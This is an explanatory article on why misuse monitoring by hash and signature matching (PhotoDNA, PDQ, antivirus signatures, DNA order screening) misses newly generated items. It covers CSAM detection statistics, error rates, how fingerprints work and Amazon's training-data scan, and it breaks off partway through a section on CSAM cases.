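# Why misuse monitoring built on known-item matching fails against generative models

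## What known-item matching is and what it assumes

Known-item matching finds harmful material by comparing each new item with a list of items that people have already confirmed to be harmful. Internet platforms use it against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), antivirus programs against malicious software, mail services against spam, and companies that make DNA to order against requests for dangerous sequences. The method relies on harmful items reappearing. Generative models, which are AI systems that produce images, text, code or biological sequences, can create harmful items that have never existed before and so are not on the list.

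### One image through the system

In *Rethinking the Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery on the Internet*, Bursztein, Bright and colleagues (2019) found that a single image had appeared 491,200 times in reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such imagery.

When an item first appears, no list contains it, so somebody has to find it. That may be a user who reports it, a police officer searching a seized phone, or an analyst at a hotline such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that looks for CSAM and works to have it removed.

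A trained person then decides whether the image meets the legal definition. At the IWF, an assessor views every image, grades its severity and records what it shows, and a separate team checks the grading. Some images are hard to judge. A close-up may give no clue to who is in it, and an older teenager may look like an adult. Assessors then rely on police intelligence about previously identified victims. Hotlines generally treat agreement among three independent reviewers as the goal.

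This stage seems to work well, at least for the one list that outsiders have audited in full. Concentrix (2024), a content moderation company, had nine moderators review all 538,922 images and videos on NCMEC's list, with two independent reviews of each. They flagged 59 items, about one in 9,000. Fifty-five fell outside the federal definition, including five cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days. The audit is good evidence that the entries are correct, but it did not test how often matching software wrongly pairs an innocent picture with a correct entry.

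Once people have confirmed the image, software computes its fingerprint, or hash, a short code that every later comparison uses instead of the image. Some hashes match only identical files, while perceptual hashes still match after resizing and light editing.

The list-keeper then sends the fingerprint, never the picture, to companies and police forces. According to IWF's *All-time hash data*, the charity's list held 3,224,085 fingerprints at the end of 2025, including 317,101 added that year, and 54 member organisations subscribed to it. List-keepers also share their work. In *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, IWF announced an arrangement that lets companies get one type of its fingerprints through NCMEC's platform too.

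When someone uploads the image again, the platform computes the upload's fingerprint in the same way and looks it up. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, reduces this step to the question "is this number in the database" in *Separating fact from fiction*. The British communications regulator Ofcom describes the procedure in more detail for a related problem, intimate pictures shared without consent, in its *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026). Under the draft, a platform should check an upload before other users can see it or as soon as practicable afterwards, and should check the material it already stores within a reasonable time.

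After a match, the platform still has to decide whether to remove the item automatically or review it first. Under the draft code, this depends partly on whether someone had confirmed the matching database entry as abusive when it was added. The first match with an unconfirmed entry goes to review. For most other matches, the platform may remove the item automatically if it has enough confidence in its technology, and otherwise reviews it. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* (2026) advises more human checking where a platform has tuned its software to catch as much as possible, since that setting produces more false alarms.

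Platforms remove confirmed CSAM, report it to NCMEC or another authority, and may act against the account, according to *Understanding CSAM detection* by the Tech Coalition, an industry group. An NCMEC analyst reviews the report, estimates where the people involved are, and refers usable leads to the police. The analyst seldom learns what happened next. Bursztein and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of reports carried any feedback from investigators.

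The list needs continual upkeep. Under Ofcom's draft code, platforms should add abusive images they find missing from it, remove incorrect entries, and review at least every six months how strictly the software matches.

### The same design elsewhere

Antivirus software works the same way. Analysts confirm that a program is malicious and extract a signature, a pattern of bytes or code that identifies it. The scanner on each customer's computer then compares files with the accumulated signatures. Sexton draws this parallel in answer to critics who regard image matching as new and untested.

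Bulk-mail filters rely on spammers sending nearly the same message to many people. When some recipients report the message, the filter's operator stores a fingerprint of the text or of a distinctive part of it, and other mail servers can then use that fingerprint to block the remaining copies.

DNA synthesis companies compare each order with a database of sequences of concern, meaning DNA, RNA or protein sequences that could contribute to the harm a toxin or pathogen does. If an order closely resembles an entry, a specialist reviews the sequence and the customer. Most entries come from organisms that biologists have studied, and few if any come from earlier attempts at misuse. Screeners therefore expect a known pathogen's gene to appear again, whoever orders it.

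### The recurrence assumption

All four systems assume recurrence, which means that a harmful item, or a close copy of it, will reappear after somebody has put it on the list. This assumption fails if the item either never reappears or reappears looking too different from the listed version for the comparison to succeed.

Where both parts hold, the method has several advantages. Comparing short codes takes so little computation that a platform can check every upload. False alarms are rare when the list is clean and the comparison strict, and with exact matching almost all of them come from wrong entries in the list. The software also doesn't have to interpret the image. Whether a picture shows a child and whether it is illegal are hard questions, and a person has already answered them, with time to think and colleagues to consult. In principle, that one judgement serves for all 491,200 later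 appearances, which spares moderators from viewing the image again and the child from being seen again.

Matching had a large effect on reporting. In July 2009, reports to NCMEC from online services overtook reports from the public for the first time, and Bursztein and colleagues note that this coincided with Microsoft's release of PhotoDNA, an image-matching tool. Reports from services then roughly doubled each year on average, though growth in users and uploads must account for part of the rise. Matching did not save labor for NCMEC's analysts, who still reviewed reports by hand and could not keep up with the volume.

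The same study gives mixed evidence on whether material recurs. Among images that came up more than once, the median gap between first and last report was 257 days, and a tenth kept resurfacing over about three years. The researchers regard these figures as underestimates. But 84% of the distinct images in the data, and 91% of the videos, came up only once.

That 84% probably overstates how much of the material was new. The researchers identified files by exact fingerprints, so they counted a resized copy of an old picture as a new one. Most reports came from online services, many of which already used tools that catch altered copies, so a fair number of the one-off files were probably old pictures in slightly different form. The percentage also counts each distinct file once. The image with 491,200 appearances therefore has the same weight as a picture uploaded a single time, though it makes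 up around 2% of the 20.6 million images in the reports. Even after these corrections, a good deal of the material was probably new to the clearing house. The data end in September 2017, so abuse imagery was only partly recurrent well before image generators came into wide use. The researchers were already calling for software that could recognise abusive content without a list of known items.

### Four measures of error

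Any comparison between matching and its alternatives depends on four quantities. Suppose that a platform screens a million uploads, of which 1,000 are harmful, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 800 | 100 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 998,900 | 999,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) gives the standard definitions of recall, false positive rate and precision, and the table supplies the values:

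- Recall is the share of harmful items that the system flags: 800 out of 1,000, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the system flags: 100 out of 999,000, or about 0.01%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful: 800 out of 900, or about 89%.
- The base rate is the share of all screened items that are harmful: 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate, but precision also depends on the base rate, the share of uploads that are harmful. Suppose only 100 of the million uploads were harmful and the software performed exactly as before. It would flag 80 harmful items and still raise about 100 false alarms. Precision would drop to 44%, so more than half of the people whose uploads were flagged would have done nothing wrong, even though the false positive rate had not changed. Harmful items are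 rare on most services, so even a false positive rate that looks negligible can produce a queue of mostly mistakes.

A matching system's recall depends on which harmful items are counted. Ofcom's draft guidance asks platforms to look for misses among material that the software did not flag, and it treats as a false negative any illegal item that the technology "was intended to detect under its current configuration". On a natural reading, a picture that nobody had ever listed would not count as a miss, because no matching system could have been intended to find it. This is a fair test of whether the software works, but it can yield a recall close to 100% on a service where most of the harmful material goes undetected. A measure of overall protection has to count every harmful item, listed or not.

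### What follows from novelty

A person with a generative model can produce a new picture, message or program as easily as an earlier offender could copy an old one. Some of these models run only on their developers' servers, where the developers can refuse and record requests. Open-weight models have parameters that anyone can download and run without those servers, so their developers can't see how they are used.

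Matching misses new items because they have no entry to match, and a faster lookup or a better fingerprint will not create one. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, states that hash matching does not identify CSAM that nobody has hashed before, and recommends using it alongside other tools. Matching already missed newly taken photographs before generative models existed, but those models can change how much of the material is new.

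The arrival of new images gives no reason to think that matching has stopped catching old ones, as critics sometimes conclude. The lookup for a listed image runs the same way whatever else people upload, and its fingerprint doesn't change however many synthetic images appear. Matching does miss old items when someone alters them so heavily that the fingerprint no longer matches, and AI editing tools may make such alteration easier. That is a weakness in the resemblance part of the assumption, and the evidence for it has to come from testing fingerprints on altered copies rather than counting new images.

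Matching remains useful because known material still circulates. Sexton, writing in June 2026, describes repeated uploads of images, some of which have circulated for decades. Synthetic images can recur too, and once an analyst has confirmed and listed one, the system catches its copies as it would catch copies of a photograph. A platform may therefore stop as many images as it did the year before, but a smaller share of the total.

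In November 2026 the British government announced codes that extend matching against known CSAM to pornography sites and require other platforms to match for terrorist material (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material*, 2026). The announcement is evidence that the government has confidence in matching, but it includes no measurements of how well matching performs. According to the IWF's head of policy, the same codes also make services responsible for taking steps against CSAM that is not on any list.

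## How fingerprints are made and compared

A cryptographic hash identifies one exact file. SHA-256, a widely used example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits (ones and zeros), and changing a single pixel of a picture flips about half of them. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. Different hashes show that the files differ, but not whether they differ by one pixel or the whole picture.

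Messaging apps and websites often compress or shrink pictures, and each change produces a new file whose cryptographic hash is unrelated to the original's. A perceptual hash can still match the altered copy because it gives similar pictures similar codes.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022) illustrates perceptual hashing with a simple example. Software turns a photograph grey, divides it into a five-by-five grid, and writes a 1 or a 0 for each square depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average. The example photograph becomes 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Compressing the file alters many pixels but hardly changes the average brightness of a square, so the code stays the same or nearly the same.

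Hashes used in practice extract more detail than this. Microsoft's PhotoDNA also divides the picture into squares, but measures the edges within them. Other hashes break the picture down into wave patterns, and Apple's NeuralHash uses a neural network.

### PDQ step by step

PhotoDNA is the de facto standard for finding CSAM, but Microsoft restricts access to it, so McKeown and Buchanan had to leave it out of their tests in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques* (2022). PDQ is easier to examine because Facebook, now Meta, published its code. In *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company credits pHash, an older public hash, as the inspiration for PDQ.

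The steps below follow pkg.go.dev's *pdq* (2026), the documentation for a version of PDQ in the Go programming language.

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It discards the colour and keeps only the brightness of each pixel.
3. It blurs the result by averaging neighbouring pixels and reduces it to 64 by 64. Fine detail disappears here.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns of light and dark. One number might measure how far the picture fades from bright on the left to dark on the right, and another how strongly it alternates from top to bottom. The software keeps a 16 by 16 block of these numbers, 256 in all, for the broadest patterns.
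5. It finds the median of the 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the rest.

The result is a 256-bit fingerprint of the picture's broad layout of light and dark. It contains no information about colour or small features, and the procedure does not identify objects or people.

The software also gives each picture a quality score from 0 to 100, based on the contrast between neighbouring areas. A nearly blank picture has almost no wave patterns to measure, so tiny accidental differences determine the bits of its fingerprint. Meta recommends discarding fingerprints with a score of 49 or less.

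To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the positions at which they differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. The short codes 10110010 and 10010011, for example, differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. PDQ distances range from 0 to 256, and Meta's documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match when the distance is 31 or less. Raising this limit, called the similarity threshold, makes the matching looser because fingerprints can differ in more positions and still match.

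In a passage quoted in pkg.go.dev's *gopdq* (2026), Meta's designers leave the matching threshold to whoever builds the system rather than fixing it in the algorithm, and report good results on their test data with "30, 20, or less".

Matching has to allow for small differences between fingerprints, even when a copy looks perfect. Two programs that both follow the PDQ steps can produce slightly different fingerprints for the same file, because they shrink pictures in slightly different ways. McKeown and Buchanan made altered copies of 250,000 photographs and found that heavy compression changed the PDQ fingerprint by only 2.4 bits on average. But only 23% of the compressed copies kept exactly the same fingerprint, so a system that required identical fingerprints would have missed the other 77%.

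Enlarging the photographs by 50% changed 6 bits of the fingerprint on average, and reducing them to small Windows thumbnails changed about 18. A threshold of 31 bits therefore catches nearly all of the compressed and enlarged copies and most of the thumbnails.

Fuzzy hashing of programs and alignment of DNA sequences also combine a compact description, a measure of resemblance and a cut-off, as image fingerprinting does.

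### The chance of an accidental match

A simple model gives the probability that two unrelated pictures will match by accident. Suppose that a coin toss decided every bit of both fingerprints. At each of the 256 positions, the two bits would then differ with probability one half. The distance would follow a binomial distribution with these values:

- mean: 256 × ½ = 128
- variance: 256 × ½ × ½ = 64
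- standard deviation: √64 = 8

The recommended threshold of 31 is 97 bits below the mean, or about 12 standard deviations. The probability of a distance that small is roughly 1 in 10<sup>37</sup>. A platform that compared a billion uploads with a list of 3.2 million fingerprints, about the size of the IWF's, would make about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> comparisons and could still expect no accidental matches.

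Real photographs fit this model well on average but not at the extremes. McKeown and Buchanan compared about 50 million random pairs drawn from a million Flickr pictures. The mean PDQ distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation was 8.2, almost exactly as the model predicts. But the closest pair of photographs was 10 bits apart, well inside the threshold, whereas the closest of 50 million pairs of coin-toss codes should be about 84 bits apart.

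The two images in that pair may have been near-copies, such as shots of the same scene taken a second apart, because the researchers had removed only exact duplicates. Near-copies are one reason real images collide more often than the model predicts. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 21 image fingerprints on product photographs from Amazon listings, where sellers reuse pictures and photograph similar goods in the same way. Near-copies accounted for most of the false matches.

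Unrelated pictures can also have similar fingerprints because they share a layout. Many photographs have a bright sky above dark ground, or a face in the middle of a plain background, and PDQ keeps little besides the layout. Its 256 bits are therefore not independent, and two pictures that agree on the broadest patterns are more likely to agree on others. Anything else that pictures share has a similar effect. When McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border round unrelated photographs, the average PDQ distance between them fell from 128 bits to 123. For Blockhash, another 256-bit hash, it fell from 126 to 84. Screenshots from one app, memes in one template and scanned pages plausibly have this problem too, since much of each picture is the same.

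The number of false matches grows in proportion to the length of the list. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, if the average chance of a false match is *p* for each comparison and the list has *N* entries, each harmless upload produces *Np* false matches on average. They set *p* at one in ten million and had 98,985 entries, which gives about one false match per hundred harmless uploads. With 3.2 million entries, the same *p* would give about one for every three. Limiting false alarms to one per million uploads against a list of that size would require a *p* of around 3 in 10<sup>13</sup>. A test on 50 million pairs cannot confirm a rate that low, so a platform has to measure false alarms on its own traffic and with its own list.

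### What a looser threshold gains and costs

Raising the threshold catches more heavily altered copies, but it also matches more harmless pictures. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) raised PDQ's threshold to 0.325 of the bits, or about 83, to recognise pictures despite larger changes. At that setting, 1% of harmless images matched. On a service with a million harmless uploads, that rate would produce about 10,000 false alarms.

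A strict limit on false matches makes detectors miss more altered copies. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested copy detectors on altered images, including some with much harsher changes than compression. When they limited false matches to one in ten million comparisons, the best detectors, which were neural networks trained for the task, recognised at most 75.5% of the altered images.

Researchers have also found that some edits move a picture's fingerprint far outside the threshold while leaving the picture easy to recognise. They have also found that deliberate attacks can cause both missed and false matches, though Ofcom noted in 2022 that there was little evidence on how well such attacks would work against systems in real use.

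### Amazon's scan of AI training data

The largest public example of a loose threshold comes from Amazon. During 2025 the company scanned pictures and videos from the public web before using them to train AI models, and compared them with fingerprints of known CSAM. Amazon (2026) gave the results in an April 2026 letter to Senator Charles Grassley. The scan flagged 1,098,047 items. Amazon removed them all from the training data and reported them to NCMEC. Human reviewers later confirmed 4,376 of them, and Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671 reports.

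The precision of the scan was therefore 4,376 out of 1,098,047, or 0.4%. About 250 items were flagged for each one that reviewers confirmed.

The false positive rate was still low. Amazon says on its child safety page that it scanned "billions" of items, without giving an exact figure. The false positive rate was about 0.11% if the total was one billion, and about 0.05% if it was two billion. Precision was so poor because confirmed CSAM made up no more than about four of every million items scanned. Even with a tenth as many false alarms and the same 4,376 confirmed items, precision would have been only about 4%.

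Amazon chose this setting deliberately. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the company used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives, according to *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, The Star's reprint of Bloomberg's report. This is a sensible choice for cleaning training data, because losing a million harmless pictures out of billions does a developer little harm, while leaving abuse imagery in the data could affect what the model produces.

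Amazon's loose matching threshold was a poor basis for reports to NCMEC, whose analysts have to work through what companies send. The reports also lacked details about where the material came from, and the head of NCMEC's reporting service told Bloomberg that her staff could do nothing with them. Amazon could have used the loose threshold to filter the data and had people check the matches before reporting any. Human reviewers already verify matches at Amazon Photos, its picture storage service, which reported 21,437 images in 2025.

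The public evidence doesn't settle whether the loose threshold was worthwhile even as a filter. Amazon has given the number of false alarms but not the number of confirmed items that a stricter threshold would have missed. The extra million flags helped little if a strict setting would have found 4,300 of the 4,376 confirmed items, but a lot if it would have found only 1,000. Amazon's two accounts also omit which hash it used and whether the false matches were spread across the list or came mostly from a few entries, such as nearly blank pictures. If a few entries were responsible, removing them might have helped more than tightening the threshold. Amazon has since added more filters, which it says have substantially reduced the false positive rate.

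People misread Amazon's reports to NCMEC twice. NCMEC's reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Amazon ticked it because the material came from AI training data. In July 2025, a New York Times article about a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Bloomberg revealed in January 2026 that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, then described all 380,000 as matches with known CSAM. Pfefferkorn added an update the next day pointing out that many were probably false matches.

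Amazon's review found that the vast majority of the flagged items were neither AI-generated nor known CSAM, so the 2025 total is not evidence of a surge in either.

### Resemblance and category

A loose enough threshold would begin to catch new abuse images as well as altered copies of old ones, but only because it would match unrelated images of all kinds.

A perceptual hash measures whether two pictures look alike as a whole. In Ofcom's example, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, but two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may. A picture is illegal because of what it depicts, which usually can't be determined from its broad layout of light and dark. The fingerprint of a newly made abuse image will therefore tend to differ from the listed fingerprints about as much as a holiday photograph's does.

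In terms of error rates, let *D* be the distance from an upload to the nearest entry on the list, and let *t* be the threshold. The software flags the upload whenever *D* is at most *t*. If *D* has roughly the same distribution for new harmful images as for harmless ones, then for every value of *t*

P(*D* ≤ *t* | new and harmful) ≈ P(*D* ≤ *t* | harmless).

The left side is recall on new material, and the right side is the false positive rate. At a setting that flags 1% of harmless pictures, the system would find about 1% of the new abuse images, no better than picking uploads at random. Raising the threshold increases both rates equally until the system flags everything.

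Matching sometimes finds unlisted images from a series that analysts already know. A new photograph taken in the same room and from the same camera position as a listed one may well fall within the matching threshold, and so may another frame from the same video. These matches depend on shared scenery, so an image with a different background and pose is no more likely to match than an unrelated image, however similar the abuse.

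Some newer fingerprints respond to what a picture shows. General-purpose neural networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP turn an image into a long list of numbers that reflects its subject. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that this helps when someone has heavily rearranged a picture but risks matching different photographs of the same object. Such a match is an error in copy detection, but it is closer to what a platform wants when looking for new material. However, a match then no longer means that a person has already examined this picture and found it illegal, because the software is estimating what the picture contains, as a classifier does.

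## Why newly generated items are missing from the list

List-keepers normally add an item only after somebody has found it in use, so its first deliveries get past the matching software. A delivery here means one arrival of the item at a system that checks for matches, whether as an upload, an email, a downloaded program or a DNA order. The more deliveries are still to come when the item is listed, the more matching can catch.

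### The limit for a single item

Suppose that an item arrives *n* times in all, and that its entry reaches the matching software just after the *k*-th arrival. The software has no chance of stopping the first *k* deliveries. It can stop at most the other *n* − *k*, which is a share of (*n* − *k*)/*n*. It will also miss some of these, for instance because someone has altered the item. If it recognises a share *s* of the deliveries that arrive after listing, called its sensitivity, then

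share of deliveries stopped = *s* × (*n* − *k*)/*n*.

If an image arrives 10,000 times and goes on the list after the 100th, the software can stop at most 9,900 of those deliveries, or 99%. With a sensitivity *s* of 0.98, it stops about 97%. If an item arrives only once, *k* is also 1, because somebody had to receive the item before anyone could list it. The software then can't stop any deliveries, however high *s* is.

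*k* depends on every delay between an item's first delivery and a working list entry. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review an image or video at least three times before its fingerprint goes on the shared list. Each platform also has its own *k*. At the end of 2025, 78 companies used NCMEC's list, while just over 300 had sent reports to NCMEC during the year. Some of the others may use different lists, but for a platform with no list, *k* equals *n* for every item.

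Rare items may never get an entry. In Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail*, a study of software downloads, more than 83% of the files remained unclassified two years after they first appeared. Most were probably harmless, but signatures gave no protection against any harmful ones.

Phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords, provides a measured example. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, tracked visits to phishing pages in 2018 and 2019. The average attack lasted 21 hours from first victim to last, and security services detected it nine hours in. Only 37.73% of the visits came after detection, so about 62% would still have gone ahead even if every browser had blocked each page as soon as it was detected. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because the researchers counted pages that loaded and so would have missed people already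 turned back by a browser warning.

### Old and new items together

On a real service, some harmful deliveries are copies of old items and others are items that arrive only once. Let *f* be the share of harmful deliveries that are new in this sense, and let *c* be the share of old-item deliveries that arrive after listing. Recall over all harmful deliveries is then

recall = *s* × *c* × (1 − *f*).

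The table uses invented numbers. The middle column assumes that *s* is 0.98 and *c* is 0.99, and the last column assumes flawless software and instant listing.

| New items as a share of harmful deliveries | Recall, realistic matching | Recall, perfect matching |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 92% | 95% |
| 60% | 39% | 40% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

If 1,000 deliveries of old items arrive, the realistic system stops 970 and misses 30. If 1,500 deliveries of new items arrive as well, it still stops 970 but misses 1,530. New items then make up 60% of deliveries, and catching every old item would raise recall by about one percentage point.

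The value of *f* has to come from counting deliveries, but many published figures count distinct files. Li, Roundy and colleagues report in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* that the share of known malware files that appeared on only one machine rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015. The share of infections that involved a new file could be much lower. If 86 of 100 files appeared on one machine each and the other 14 appeared on 1,000 machines each (an invented number), the one-off files would make up 86 of 14,086 deliveries, or 0.6%.

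Figures for abuse imagery also depend heavily on how people count. Meta's *Analyzing the intention behind harm in order to prevent it* covers two months of reports from Facebook and Instagram to NCMEC. More than 90% of the content was the same as, or visually similar to, previously reported content, and copies of six videos made up more than half. But companies find known material far more easily than new material, so these figures are weak evidence of how much of all uploaded content was new.

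NCMEC's totals for 2025 show less repetition. Companies reported 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were distinct, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were distinct. If none of the distinct files had been on the list in January and each had been added after its first report, matching could have stopped at most 53% of the images and 72% of the videos. The actual limit for the reported material was higher because many of the files were already on the list from earlier years.

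### Three kinds of new item

An altered copy is a listed item that someone has resized, cropped or edited but that a person would still recognise. A functional variant does the same job as a listed item but has a different make-up, such as a rewritten program that steals the same files or a reworded message for the same scam. Abel, Alexanian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond sequence similarity*, give the example of a redesigned toxin that binds the same target in the body as a natural one but shares little sequence with any known protein. A wholly new item has no listed counterpart, such as an image someone generates from a written description.

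People who run matching systems can improve their fingerprints, enlarge their lists or share entries faster. These measures help to different degrees:

| | Better fingerprints | Larger lists | Faster sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copy | Yes | Only if the list includes that version or one close to it | Yes, by getting the original listed sooner |
| Functional variant | Only if the fingerprint captures something the variant has to keep | Yes, if experts can predict the variant | Only for repeat deliveries |
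| Wholly new item | No | No | Only for repeat deliveries |

Better fingerprints raise *s*, so they work best on altered copies. Faster sharing lowers *k*, which matters most for items that recur a few times. If an item arrives five times, listing it after the first delivery instead of the fourth raises the limit from 20% to 80%. For an item that arrives 10,000 times, cutting *k* from 100 to 10 raises the limit only from 99% to 99.9%.

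Predicting variants is the only way to list an item before anyone delivers it, which makes *k* zero. Abel and colleagues describe using software to predict working variants of dangerous proteins and adding those variants to screening databases. Prediction is more promising for proteins than for scam emails. Most changes to a protein's sequence would destroy its function, while a writer can reword a scam email almost without limit.

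Blocking everything unfamiliar would catch new items of all three kinds, but it would also block many harmless ones. Li and colleagues found that among program files found on only one machine, harmless files outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. Much ordinary software produces unique files, for example by writing a licence key into the program. An antivirus company that blocked every file it had never seen would therefore stop about 80 harmless files for each malicious one.

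### What may still recur

Every generated item can be new when someone makes it, but it stops being new if people share it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff categorised more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. Once staff have labelled a file, NCMEC's systems recognise it in later reports. Coverage depends mainly on how often people send each item, however they made it. A message written for one recipient arrives only once, and a picture that someone generates at home and never uploads doesn't reach a scanning system.

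Even when each item is different, people may reuse what they need to make or deliver it. This includes source images, model files, websites, accounts, patterns of behavior and any structure an item must have to work.

The same source images recur when people use AI to edit existing material. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 145,000 reports of users engaging with or altering an abuse file through AI tools. The uploaded file may already be on a list even if the result is new, and the company running the tool can check the upload against that list before generating anything. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these files were known.

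Model files recur because many people download the same ones. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-weight models, which offenders adapt to produce it. Some companies block uploads of model files whose cryptographic hashes are on a list of known abusive models. Blocking one file could prevent many new images. But these hashes miss a model that someone has changed slightly, so Kale and colleagues call for a model fingerprint that tolerates small changes. Blocking uploads also does not remove copies already on people's computers.

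Modified models may be recognisable by what they specialise in. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), which examines the law on abuse imagery and on intimate images shared without consent, cites research that classified small add-on files for image models by specialisation. Unlike matching, this would help to find abusive models that are not on any list. Whether the law on illegal images covers model files is unsettled. Existing guidance treats data that can be converted into images as equivalent to the images, but being able to classify a model file is weaker evidence than being able to recover an image from it.

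Websites can outlast the messages that lead people to them. Oest and colleagues found phishing campaigns that stayed online at a single domain name for up to nine months, and the largest tenth of attacks drew 89.13% of the victims. A list of web addresses can therefore stop a campaign even if the criminals word every email differently. Kale and colleagues note that simple text searches also find "nudifying" services, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, but that little is being done to remove them from search results and app stores.

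A company that runs its model on its own servers can ban an account, which stops the user from generating anything more with it, at least until they open another. Behaviour may carry over from one account to the next. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It could describe the activity using ATT&CK, an existing catalogue of attackers' techniques, even though the activity covered 482 of the catalogue's sub-techniques. Anthropic chose accounts with enough detail to classify, so the study can't show how many other accounts would have fitted the catalogue.

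Malicious programs also have to do certain things once they run, whether a person or a model wrote them. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) traces 405 malware samples connected with AI, some only by their branding. Twelve had reached computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, whose existing methods, including behavioural analysis, detected all of them. This is limited support for the view that new code can be detected by its familiar behaviour. The researchers started from samples that somebody had already identified, so they could not count programs that everyone had missed, and their data from customers' computers end in June 2025.

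### Why the cost of variation matters

People could make new versions of harmful items long before generative AI. Malware authors had cheap or free tools for this, and anyone could reword an email. But another version is worth making only if the offender gains more from it than they spend on it.

Suppose a new version costs *m* to make and each delivery that gets through is worth *v* to the offender. If list-keepers add the version after *k* deliveries and matching then stops the rest, the offender profits only when *k* × *v* is greater than *m*. With invented figures of $200 per version and $1 per delivery, the offender needs more than 200 deliveries before listing to profit, so a list-keeper who acts after 100 makes the attempt a loss. If the cost of a version falls to 50 cents, a single delivery is enough. The offender can then afford a different item for every target, which brings *n*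 down to 1 and coverage to zero.

Fast listing can thus discourage offenders only while new versions are expensive to make. The calculation leaves out other expenses, such as accounts and websites, and it fits fraud better than abuse imagery, which many people make or trade without seeking money. For imagery, generators mainly reduce the skill and effort needed, since they let people without expertise make realistic pictures.

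Cheaply generated variants may still share a detectable structure. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) found in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* that an AI model could write working variants of a malicious program for $0.41 to $0.73 each, but that a single signature could match the structure they all shared.

Security analysts have long ranked evidence of an attack by how hard it is for the attacker to change. David Bianco set out the best-known ranking in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013), which runs from file hashes at the bottom to the attacker's habits and methods at the top. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1* points out that hashes are also easy for defenders to collect and put into security tools, while methods are harder to identify and use.

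*Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) turns the ranking into a procedure for writing detection rules. Analysts first look for signs that appear however an attacker carries out a technique. They then choose the signs most specific to malicious activity and add exceptions for harmless cases, using details that an attacker would find hard to fake. The exceptions are necessary because a sign that no attacker can avoid may also appear in an administrator's ordinary work, so making a rule harder to evade can produce more false alarms.

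## Child sexual abuse imagery

Platforms use hash lists to block copies of known CSAM, and investigators use them to avoid re-examining the same pictures. Generative models create problems for both groups.

### The lists and their keepers

At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million fingerprints with companies, nearly four times as many as were on the IWF's list. Interpol also maintains a database, according to *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes. *CaseLinker* (2026), a paper on software for comparing child exploitation cases, lists some tools that work with such databases. One is Google's CSAI Match, which finds known videos. Another is a Meta program that lets companies share fingerprints and switch to better hashing methods as they appear.

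Companies keep private lists too. Civitai, a website that hosts AI models, stores fingerprints of images it has removed so that users can't upload them again, according to the *Safety by Design for Generative AI* progress reports from Thorn, a non-profit that develops child-safety technology.

NCMEC also runs matching software on the reports it receives. Its staff label each new file with the type of content, the child's apparent age range and details such as violence, and the software then applies those labels to later copies. Staff labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Without matching, analysts would have to view far more duplicates and have less time for images nobody has examined.

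People can also ask to have a picture of themselves added to a list. NCMEC's Take It Down service produces a fingerprint of a nude or sexual image taken before the person turned 18, and participating platforms look for copies. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos. Report Remove, which the IWF runs with the helpline Childline, offers British children a similar service.

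### Four cases

Hash lists work best on copied photographs. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over 20 years. A platform with the matching hashes can stop most such copies at upload. When a copy does get onto a website, NCMEC asks the company to remove it, and removal took 2.6 days on average in 2025.

If someone alters a known image with AI, matching can still detect it only if the edit leaves its fingerprint within the match threshold. McKeown and Buchanan's results for compressed and resized photographs give little guidance on how often AI edits move the fingerprint outside that threshold.

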